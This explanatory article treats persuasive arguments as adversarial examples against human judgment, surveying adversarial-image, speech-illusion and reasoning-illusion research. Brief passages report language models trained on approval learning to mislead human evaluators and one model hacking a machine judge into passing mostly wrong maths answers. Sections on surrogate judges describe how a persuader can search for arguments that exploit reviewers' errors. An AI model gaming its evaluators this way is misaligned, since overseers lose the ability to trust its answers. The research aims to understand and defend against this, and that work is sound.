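# Persuasive arguments as adversarial examples against human judgment

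## What it means to call an argument an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is any system that assigns inputs to categories, such as a spam filter that sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail. Work on adversarial examples began with spam filters in the early 2000s and spread to neural networks around 2013. In 2018 a few people who work on AI safety asked whether arguments can be adversarial examples too. Someone who reads an argument and decides whether to believe its conclusion is also classifying an input, as "accept" or "reject", and sometimes gets it wrong. If a search through many possible arguments can find the ones that trigger those errors, a convincing argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion than it seems.

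The question matters in practice because developers commonly train language models to produce answers that people approve of, and that training is a search for what people will accept.

### An image that a classifier gets wrong

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. An image classifier labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looks to a person like coloured static. The result still looks like the same panda, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the pattern changes each pixel by too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

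Finding a pattern like this takes the same mathematics as training the network. In training, a program calculates which way to adjust each of the network's internal numbers to reduce its error. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an attacker who leaves the network unchanged and instead adjusts each pixel in the direction calculated to increase the error.

Why should such tiny adjustments be enough? Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. By matching the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, the attacker makes all the changes push the score the same way, and the score rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, random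 changes typically move the score by only about ε*m*√*n*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the chosen pattern moves the score nearly 400 times as far as random static of the same faintness. (Neural networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them, and mostly it does.)

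High accuracy on ordinary test inputs does not guarantee accuracy on others. In the same paper, one kind of network misread 0.94% of the unaltered images in a standard test set of handwritten digits and 89.4% of the altered ones. Davis cites a starker result from Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was wrong in most directions, so the spheres still contained points it would misclassify.

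### What the definition requires

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Elsayed and colleagues adopt this definition and correct two common misreadings of it.

An adversarial example is an input that causes a mistake. If it were defined as an input on which a machine and a human disagree, nobody could build one against a human, since a human's answer cannot differ from the human answer. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. There is a correct answer, people in a hurry are probably bad at finding it, and we want the model to give the correct answer rather than the hurried one.

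The alteration also does not have to be invisible. Requiring that would again exclude human victims by definition, because a person who now sees a dog where there was a cat has perceived a change. It would exclude arguments even more clearly, since a reader can see every word of an argument, including the misleading ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term more narrowly. Its standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning describes adversarial examples as similar to some original sample and often imperceptible to humans. A persuader could create an argument that fits this description by altering one step of a sound argument. Most misleading arguments are not made that way, so calling them adversarial examples depends on the broader definition.

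Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), sort attacks by how much freedom the attacker has, and arguments can be sorted the same way. The most constrained attacker receives an input and must preserve its content. Attackers with more freedom may submit anything that contains the required content (any picture of a cat, say), or anything that would look genuine to a human. The least constrained attacker may submit anything. A lawyer with an assigned side is close to the required-content case, because the conclusion is fixed and the lawyer chooses everything else. The same is true of the adviser in consultancy, an experimental setting in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. A propagandist who may also choose which falsehood to promote has more freedom and should find the task easier.

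### From images to arguments

The parts of the image case correspond to parts of an argument's reception as follows.

| Image classification | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Image | An argument, with the question it answers |
| Classifier | The judge: the person or model that reads an argument and accepts or rejects its conclusion |
| Attacker | The persuader: the person, model or process that produces or selects the argument shown to the judge |
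| Label the classifier gives | The verdict: acceptance or rejection, sometimes with a degree of confidence |
| True label | The ground truth: whether the conclusion is in fact true |
| Error rate under attack | The false-positive rate: the share of arguments for false conclusions that the judge accepts |
| Effort spent on the search | Search strength: how many candidate arguments the persuader tries, or how long it trains, against a measure of persuasiveness |
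| Query access | The ability to show the judge trial arguments and see the verdicts |
| Substitute model | The surrogate judge: a model of the judge that the persuader searches against in the judge's place |
| Transfer | An argument built to mislead one judge also misleads another |

An adversarial argument is then an argument for a false conclusion, found by searching for what a judge will accept.

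The false-positive rate is the share of arguments for false conclusions that a judge accepts, which is different from the judge's overall error rate. Suppose a judge reads 50 arguments for true conclusions and accepts 45, then reads 50 for false conclusions and accepts 10. The judge is right in 85 cases out of 100, and the false-positive rate is 20%. A persuader arguing for a false conclusion needs only the false-positive rate to rise. Judge hacking means raising a judge's acceptance rate by exploiting its errors rather than by being right. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a language model trained against a machine judge eventually got the judge to pass 94% of its answers to school mathematics problems, while 20% of them were correct.

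Those figures exist only because somebody knew the right answers. Ground truth is the part of the comparison that needs the most care. For images, Elsayed and colleagues relied on the label that people give the original picture when they have plenty of time, and they warned that misleading unhurried people would require a better source of truth than human labels. Arguments raise the same problem. If a conclusion counts as false only when careful readers reject the argument for it, the data cannot reveal an argument that misleads careful readers. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they can check separately, such as sums, programs that must pass tests, or questions about a text that the judge has not had time to read in full. Disputed moral and political conclusions have no answer key, so an observer who watches people change their minds cannot tell from that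 alone whether they have learned something or made an error.

The ground truth for an argument is whether its conclusion is true, regardless of whether its reasoning is flawed. In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024), Micah Clark and Selmer Bringsjord list what a program built to persuade can produce, including valid arguments for falsehoods, which use a false premise the audience already believes, and fallacious arguments for truths. The first kind counts as adversarial if the program found it by searching for what the audience would accept. The second kind does not count, however bad its logic, because whoever accepts it ends up with a true belief.

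A persuader's access to the judge differs more from the image case. The panda attack was "white-box", meaning that the attackers could inspect the whole network. No persuader can inspect a reader this way. NIST also describes "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs and sees only the outputs. Against image classifiers these often succeed within 1,000 queries, and the attacker learns more from each query when the classifier returns a confidence score as well as a label. Similarly, a persuader learns more from a judge who answers "70% convinced" than from one who answers only "no". Few people will read 1,000 drafts of an argument, but a website with many visitors can divide the drafts among them.

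The alternative is to search against a surrogate judge. Clark and Bringsjord's program uses a psychological theory of how people reason. When developers train a language model on human approval, they usually fit a second model to people's ratings and let the first search against it. Either method works only as far as the surrogate's errors transfer to people. Errors often transfer among image classifiers, even between networks with different designs and training data, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy report that averaging several models gives no significant protection. Judges have a shared blind spot when many of them make the same kind of error, so that adding judges does not remove it. Machine judges of written answers seem to share some errors and not others. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), wrong answers that misled the smallest of three related judges transferred little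 to a judge from another family, while those that misled the two larger ones transferred in part.

### Mistakes, sophisms and survivors

A bad argument can be an honest mistake. A student who misreads a theorem may write a flawed proof and believe it, without having shaped it to exploit the marker's weaknesses. The proof may still convince the marker, but only as often as errors of that kind usually do.

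Clark and Bringsjord define a sophist as someone who offers an argument in the hope that an audience will believe its conclusion, while knowing that the argument is, or could quite possibly be, invalid or based on a false premise. Their example is an argument about the death penalty: if milder punishments deter crime, then capital punishment should not be used; milder punishments do not deter crime; therefore capital punishment should be used. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise covers only the case in which milder punishments work. A listener who already favours the conclusion may well miss this.

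An argument can also mislead without anyone intending it to. Suppose a thousand amateurs each send a journal a sincere proof of the same false theorem, and the referee rejects 999 of them. The refereeing has selected the remaining proof for having its error where this referee does not look, even though its author was as honest as the others and the referee was trying to keep errors out.

Training on human approval can do the same thing on a much larger scale. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call the result unintended sophistry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of such training). They distinguish it from intended sophistry, in which researchers induce a model to mislead through its instructions, its training data or a deliberately flawed reward. A detection method that had identified one kind of planted deception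 almost perfectly did no better than chance on the unintended kind.

OpenAI's definition, read strictly, excludes the argument that survived the referee, since no attacker designed it. The definition of an adversarial argument requires a search instead of an attacker's intention. That seems right for the purpose, because the effect on the judge depends on how the argument was chosen and not on what anyone wanted. But it can make the adversary harder to describe. Gilmer and colleagues held that the term "adversarial example" needs a clear concept of an adversary, whose goals and limits a defender can write down. When the adversary is a training process or a filter, the defender has to work out what it selects for, and the people running it may not know.

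### The exchange of 2018

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, made the comparison in 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the subject. Dai wrote that machine-learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and with situations unlike their training, and that there is no evident reason why human values wouldn't have similar problems. Much of the worry concerned AI systems designed to help people. A system built to learn what people most want might in effect search for inputs on which their values give wrong answers. Asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also thought deliberate manipulators would have an advantage, because it is easy to measure whether a target has come to accept something but hard to specify what separates manipulation from useful information.

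Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly and have some knowledge of what they do and don't know, which should help them notice when something is trying to trick them. Shah granted that quick intuitive judgments would fail badly in unfamiliar situations. But explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier fails on pictures almost identical to its training data.

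Dai answered that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Intuition and reasoning do check each other, and when they conflict, people feel confused, which is a useful warning. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they would like to believe, and sometimes people are so confident in one that they disregard the other. Dai thought this check might work well enough against other humans much of the time, but doubted that it would work against a much stronger search for persuasive arguments.

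Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, instead questioned what the analogy adds. Everyone already agrees that some inputs lead people to behave badly by standards they would endorse. Both the details of the problem and the available remedies looked to him quite unlike those for machine-learning systems under attack.

Dai replied that the analogy made human errors seem more common. Dai had previously thought of them as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The analogy suggested instead that people may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, with hard-to-define edges and a great deal of bad behaviour outside it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had similarly described image classifiers as a Potemkin village, which looks sound on natural data but is revealed as a façade on unusual inputs.

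Another participant in the discussion asked how a person's values could be mistaken when there is nothing to check them against except themselves. Dai had no formal answer, but suggested that philosophical reasoning might show which extensions of our values are arbitrary. The objection is serious for values but much weaker for arguments about fact or logic, where the truth of the conclusion does not depend on the judge. These are also the arguments that experiments can test.

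### Three claims of rising strength

Dai's reply to Christiano conflates several claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that people have isolated reasoning bugs, meaning that particular forms of argument or particular puzzles lead most people to a false conclusion. A single problem can establish this if enough people get it wrong in the same way. If none of the stronger claims were true, a fairly simple remedy would be to list the bugs and teach people to recognise them.

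A stronger claim is that search finds such errors reliably, meaning that a persuader given a false conclusion and a particular judge usually finds, with a realistic amount of effort, an argument that the judge accepts. A proper test assigns the conclusions in advance, since a few striking successes could come from a persuader who tried a thousand conclusions and reported only the one that worked. It also measures how the false-positive rate changes as search strength grows. A rate that rose a little and then levelled off would count against the claim, as would one that rose only with more queries than any real judge would answer.

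The strongest claim is that for nearly every question a judge answers correctly, even on everyday subjects and with familiar kinds of argument, some slight change in the argument would lead the judge to accept a false answer. Image classifiers without special training come close to this. The digit-reading network misclassified nine in ten of the altered images, and NIST describes work that found single patterns that make a network misclassify most images they are added to. The equivalent for arguments would be a turn of phrase that persuaded almost any reader of almost any false conclusion.

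Errors could lie close to every question and still be hard to find, so evidence for the strongest claim would not show that a persuader can find them. A persuader's success at finding errors also doesn't show that they are close, because the persuader might win every time by leading the judge through forty pages on an obscure subject, far from anything the judge normally has to decide. An experimenter could test for closeness by starting with ordinary questions that judges get right unaided and counting how many of those answers a persuader can overturn with small changes.

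A "small" change is hard to define for text. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it, so counting altered words or steps gives a rough measure at best. Changes to images are simple to measure, since an attacker can shift a pixel by, say, a hundredth of its range. Researchers have used this measure to test directly whether people, too, misjudge images that differ only slightly from ones they judge correctly.

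## Adversarial images and sounds that mislead people

Researchers can't inspect a person's visual system the way an attacker can inspect a neural network, so they have designed images to fool networks and tested whether those images cause the same errors in people. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that they do, at least when people see each image for less than a tenth of a second.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

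The team took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and sorted them into three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They wanted to alter each photograph so that people would mistake its subject for the other category in the pair.

The researchers looked for alterations that would fool ten networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. In front of each network they put a layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the human eye does. Without this layer, the search might have relied on fine detail that no viewer could make out. A program then adjusted the pixels in small steps to raise the probability that the networks gave to the wrong category. It could change each pixel by at most 32 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People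 could see a change of this size, which is over thirty times the change in the panda picture, but with enough time they generally still recognised what the photograph showed.

Thirty-eight people then looked at the images in a dimly lit room. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

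People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, and any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise. The researchers therefore also showed photographs with the same kind of pattern added upside down. A flipped pattern is just as strong, but it no longer lines up with the picture, and it hardly affected two networks the team had kept aside for testing. People did worse with the aligned pattern than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 comparisons, each covering one person and one pair of categories. The 2018 paper shows the average drop in accuracy only in a chart, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, the aligned patterns raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped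 ones (95% confidence interval).

In another condition, neither answer was right. A viewer sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog". For all three pairs, people chose the category the program had targeted more often than chance. The patterns therefore steered people towards a particular answer as well as making the image harder to recognise. The effect was clear when people answered quickly and not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

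Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, but their experiment could not distinguish between them. One is that people are more robust than the networks in the experiment, which passed signals in one direction only. In human vision, later stages also send signals back to earlier ones and can correct a first impression. The other is that people with time to look are still highly vulnerable, but to images that a search against such networks doesn't find.

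### Fainter changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 levels, and removed the time limit, leaving the images on the screen until the person chose. People with unlimited time nearly always name the object in a photograph correctly, so the researchers instead showed them two almost identical versions of one photograph, say of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. They had altered one version to push networks towards the label "cat" and the other to push them towards a different label.

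Three experiments of this kind, each with about 390 people, all found a small bias in the direction the networks predicted. It averaged 3 to 7 percentage points above chance across the different sizes of change. With changes of only 2 levels, people in the omelette type of experiment picked the predicted image 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

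The researchers ruled out several other explanations, such as a preference for the sharper picture or the more distorted one. When people saw the same pair and had to say which picture looked more like the other target category, their choices shifted accordingly. A general preference for one picture would not produce that shift.

These results show that people are sensitive to the patterns, but not quite that the patterns cause mistakes, since neither omelette is a cat and so neither choice is wrong. People made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even with changes of 16 levels. With unlimited viewing, the closest result to such mistakes came from images of cats and dogs with 32-level changes. People misclassified 13.5% of the images with aligned patterns and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers thought some of this difference might arise because the aligned patterns covered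 parts of the animal that people needed to see.

In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, describes a fear that AI will be able to generate video, sound and text to manipulate one particular person, and presents the images as a reason to take that possibility seriously. The experiments are far from demonstrating this, since nothing in them was tailored to individuals, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether such patterns can change judgements like how trustworthy a politician looks.

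### Better guides to human errors

Researchers found a much larger effect when they changed the networks they searched against. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary artificial neural networks (ANNs) with "robustified" ones. During robustification, a program keeps altering the training images to cause errors, and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. The networks all had the same design and differed only in whether, and how strongly, they were trained this way.

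The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. They concentrated on changes of up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people recognising a picture. A change of 30 spread evenly across the picture would shift every number by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is more than Veerabadran and colleagues allowed when they showed people pairs of images, but less than the limit in the 2018 experiment.

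The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on their choices. Changes of size 30 made using a robustified network led people to name something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When a picture was altered towards a particular category, people reported that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, did not have this effect. The starting picture did not matter much. The rate was 55% with miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% with pure noise.

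A network that is harder to fool can be a better guide to fooling people. A plausible explanation is that an ordinary network responds to many faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, and a search for its errors finds those first because they take the smallest changes. Adversarial training removes many of these responses, so the search has to alter features that people also use, such as the shape of an ear. Training against larger changes helps only up to a point. The most effective network had trained against changes of size 3. One trained against changes of size 1 was a poorer guide, and one trained against changes of size 10 had less effect for the same amount of alteration.

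Anyone who had tested people only with the ordinary network would have concluded that human vision is stable against small changes. Both tests used the same participants and the same limit on the changes, and only the surrogate differed. So when a judge withstands an attack, the judge may be robust, or the attacker may have used a poor model of the judge to find the attack.

It is unclear whether these people made mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the category of the starting photograph, but if a program has worked a cat's face into a picture of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description of the result. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds also made little difference to what people reported. The same doubt affects tests of machines. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*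 (2025) reports that changes of at most 8 levels, when they fooled an unusually robust system, "not infrequently" altered what people saw as well. Standard benchmarks score every such case as an error by the machine. Arguments about fact are easier to score in this respect, because rewording an argument cannot make a false sum true.

### Seeing the resemblance without believing it

People can give the same answer as a fooled machine without being fooled themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures that networks had misclassified and asked them to guess the machine's label. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. One was a golden blob that the network labeled a bagel.

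People choosing between the machine's label and a random alternative picked the machine's label 74% of the time. They still did better than chance when the alternative was the machine's second choice ("pretzel", for the blob), and when they had to choose from 48 labels. The results differed little whether the experimenters asked people to think like a machine or asked "What is this?" Even when the pictures looked like television static, 81% of participants matched labels to images at better than chance rates.

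Zhou and Firestone explain this by distinguishing between looking like a thing and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A network has to choose a label from its list, so its output cannot show this difference, and the people in these experiments could not report it either. On this reading, agreement between people and machines shows that they notice some of the same features, but is little evidence of what people would believe if they could answer freely. The objection applies fully to the omelettes and to the aeroplane that people had to call a cat or a dog. It is weaker against the rest of the 2018 experiment, where the right answer was available and people missed it more often.

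Even the agreement between people and machines may be weaker than it looks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that it varied greatly between people and between images, and that much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled which images and alternative labels were used, agreement fell close to chance. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, where the changes may be too faint for the eye to register.

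### How much ordinary speech can people mishear?

The image studies mostly measure how strongly an alteration affects people. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, instead asked how common vulnerable inputs are. They used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. If the sound is "baa" but the lips form "vaa", many people hear "vaa" or "gaa", even when they know about the effect.

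The researchers drew 200 words from a collection of novels, choosing common words more often. Of these, 147 contained sounds that had proved vulnerable in earlier tests. The researchers paired the unaltered recording of each of these 147 words with a video of the speaker mouthing a slightly different word. Twenty listeners misheard 10.0% of the words from sound alone and 24.8% with the misleading video. For 17% of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

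Whole sentences were also vulnerable, though less so than single words. Guan and Valiant picked about thirty short sentences from *Little Women* that they expected the attack to work on, and showed videos of them to some 1,300 people online. The error rate rose from 13.4% with the original videos to 32.8% with the misleading ones. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". For 23 of the sentences, the misleading video raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Those 23 make up 8% or 12% of the sample they were picked from, because the paper gives its size as 300 in one place and 200 in another. Guan and Valiant suggest that sentences are harder to attack than words because listeners use the context to correct what they mishear.

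A smaller test used only sound. In 2018 a recording of the word "Laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "Yanny". To find more cases, the researchers compared 5,000 spoken words with that recording and listened to the 50 closest matches after slowing them down and weakening the low frequencies. They then played the best five to 15 people. All five divided the listeners, so the famous recording was not unique. For example, some people heard "worlds" as "yikes" and others heard it as "nights".

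Guan and Valiant note that their dubbed videos are not strictly the human equivalent of adversarial examples, because people do not normally encounter a voice that does not match the speaker's lips. So the word study shows that a large share of everyday words can be misheard under an unusual kind of attack, but not that each of those words is a slight change away from being misheard.

### How far a surrogate can be trusted

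Robustified networks may be better guides to human errors without being good models of human vision in general. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust image classifiers available. They took the classifiers two at a time and searched for pictures that one confidently labelled, for example, "lion" and the other "garbage truck". They varied the settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which kept the pictures object-like. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures, with no time limit.

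The majority answer among the other viewers predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each classifier, on the pictures aimed at it, predicted people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because whenever one in a pair matched the viewer, the other did not. But a classifier that divided up images as people do would have scored around 86%, and none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time on average, while viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

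This is compatible with the result of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls how a network behaves close to ordinary photographs, but not where its categories end further away. A robust network can therefore reveal real human weaknesses near a photograph and still model people poorly elsewhere. Comparisons with the brain are also mixed. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that small targeted changes act in a brain-like way on robustified models of human visual areas but not on standard ones. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to macaque visual cortex than other networks, and if anything slightly less similar.

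Success on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a surrogate is good either. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* describes models that predicted people's brain responses to new photographs well. Changing the photographs by 3 levels, which people cannot see, often altered those predictions dramatically. A persuader faces the same problem, because a program that accurately predicts how readers will rate ordinary essays may be badly wrong about the odd essays found by searching for high predicted ratings. Many of those essays will fail with real readers.

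The 2026 study also suggests that tests of this kind may understate human weakness. The four classifiers matched people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other classifiers, but only about half the time on pictures aimed at themselves. Every experiment on people so far resembles the easier test, because researchers always searched for examples that fool a network, never directly for ones that fool the person being tested. Reznik and colleagues say they cannot tell whether individual people have similar weaknesses of their own. If readers do, then the fact that most of them reject a set of bad arguments is only weak evidence about what a persuader could do with a better model of a particular reader.

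The sizes of these effects do not carry over from pictures to arguments. In the experiments where people made outright errors, they had mostly seen the picture for under a second, and in the 2018 experiment they had to answer within about two and a half seconds. Someone reading an argument can catch an error by going back to an earlier step, working through an example or looking up a fact, which someone who sees a picture for 63 milliseconds cannot do. But these checks also add steps at which the reader can go wrong, and the vision experiments did not measure how often people accept a bad step when they have time to think about it.

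## Invalid inferences that most people accept

Almost all readers accept some invalid inferences, even with unlimited time. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. *Illusory inferences* (Johnson-Laird and Savary, 1999) studies inferences that seem obviously valid but are not. In one of them, most people draw a conclusion that cannot be true if the premises are true.

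### The king and the ace

Billy is holding some playing cards. You have two clues about the hand, and you know that one is true and the other is false:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is no king in the hand, there is an ace.

Johnson-Laird and Savary gave this puzzle to 20 visitors to a website and asked whether there is an ace. Fifteen said there is, and the other five said there may or may not be. Nobody chose the correct answer, which is that there is no ace.

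On the usual logical reading, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This gives the following results for the four possible hands.

| Hand | "If king, then ace" | "If no king, then ace" | One true, one false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | True | True | No |
| King, no ace | False | True | Yes |
| Ace, no king | True | True | No |
| Neither | True | False | Yes |

Neither of the hands that fit the clues contains an ace, because one clue has to be false and an ace would make both true.

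The website visitors may have guessed, since they only had to pick one of three options. In a laboratory version, 16 Princeton students with no training in logic wrote their own conclusions. After reading the two statements joined by "or else" and learning that the hand contained a king, all 16 concluded that it contained an ace. On two similar-looking problems where the obvious conclusion is valid, 88% and 100% of them got it right, so they were not careless in general. Their confidence averaged 4.4 out of 5 on the problems they got wrong and 4.3 on the others, so it did not indicate whether they were right.

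### Why the ace seems to follow

According to Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the situations the premises allow, and they usually picture only what is true in each. In this problem, they imagine one hand with a king and an ace, and another with an ace and no king. Both contain an ace, so it seems to follow that there is an ace. People forget that when one clue is true the other is false, which rules out the ace. Picturing only what is true saves memory and gives the right answer for most problems.

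Johnson-Laird and Savary considered several other explanations. If the puzzle had just confused people, they should have been less confident and given a variety of wrong answers. They may have read "or else" as "and", but the website version stated that one clue was false. They may also have read "if" as "if and only if". All four hands would then fit the clues, and the right answer would be that there may or may not be an ace. Five visitors gave that answer, but the fifteen who were sure there was an ace would still be wrong.

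To avoid disputes about "if", the researchers gave 40 other students problems without it. In one problem, Albert and Charlie are absent, and exactly one of these two statements is true: "Albert or Betty is here, or both" and "Charlie or Betty is here, or both". Most students (85%) concluded that Betty is here, but that would make both statements true. If she is absent, both are false. The premises therefore contradict each other, which few students noticed. *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reports three more studies of illusions built from nested "or" statements.

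The erotetic (question-based) theory is a rival account of such errors. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, illustrate it with another card problem. People are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They are also told that Sally has a king. About 60% of people in an earlier study said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could have a king while John has the queen and someone else has the jack. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about which of two situations they are in. They then take "Sally has a king" as a complete answer and drop the other situation too early. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, add that the same process also produces correct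 reasoning, and that correct conclusions are the ones that survive further questions.

The theories make many of the same predictions. A persuader does not need to know which theory is right, as long as one of them predicts which errors people will make.

A general warning did little to protect people from the card illusions. In a small follow-up, Bonnie Meyer told some participants that the problems could be tricky and that they might feel they had the right answer when they did not. They slowed down but made the same mistakes. One participant kept repeating the premises and remarked that "something is wrong somewhere", but could not find it. More specific help worked better. Drawing people's attention to falsity, by telling them that only one premise was false, reduced the errors. In another set of experiments, people who were taught to check each conclusion twice, supposing first one premise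 and then the other to be false, did as well on the illusions as on the control problems.

More general training may help too. *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them* (Johnson-Laird, 2024) describes a method of listing the possibilities that takes about two minutes to teach. People who used it got 95% of inferences right, compared with 63% without it, although these were not specifically illusions. We don't know whether paying people for correct answers would help, since the 16 Princeton students received $5 whatever they answered.

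The card illusion has replicated well, though mostly in work by Johnson-Laird and colleagues. Fewer than 2% of nearly a thousand prospective students at the University of Padua avoided it. In an earlier study of similar problems about probability, Johnson-Laird and Savary (1996) found that 88% of participants judged an impossible outcome the more probable one at least once.

### Conclusions that people already believe

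On most subjects, readers already have some view of the conclusion, and this affects whether they think the reasoning works. Psychologists call this belief bias. In the standard experiment, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students whether conclusions followed from short arguments. Half the arguments were valid and half invalid, and half of each kind had believable conclusions.

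For example, suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, but the premises would also hold if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes. It does follow that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is much harder to believe.

Most students read the premises inside a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. The percentages who accepted each kind of conclusion were:

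| Kind of argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Some students in the second experiment saw only the premises instead of the full passage, and they showed much the same bias. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage, and repeated this at the end. Two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The experiments set no time limit and did not test whether payment or training would help.

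Other researchers have replicated the bias many times. In a clinical study, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, people judged 99% of arguments correctly when logic and belief agreed and 55% when they conflicted. The figures in Evans and colleagues' third experiment were 97% and 43%.

In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants to test whether people reason less well when they believe the conclusion, or reason equally well but apply a looser standard when calling an argument valid. The data mostly supported the second explanation, which implies that a believable conclusion raises acceptance of valid and invalid arguments alike. People differed, however, and for some of them belief may also affect the reasoning itself.

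Belief bias is less useful to a persuader than the acceptance rates suggest. The invalid arguments that people accepted had true conclusions, so they are not adversarial. When people disbelieved the conclusion, at most 13% accepted the invalid argument. The bias therefore helps a persuader confirm a falsehood that the judge already finds plausible, but helps little in introducing a surprising one. A persuader might get around this by reaching a surprising conclusion through steps that each sound plausible, but these experiments tested only single inferences.

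### Questions with a false premise

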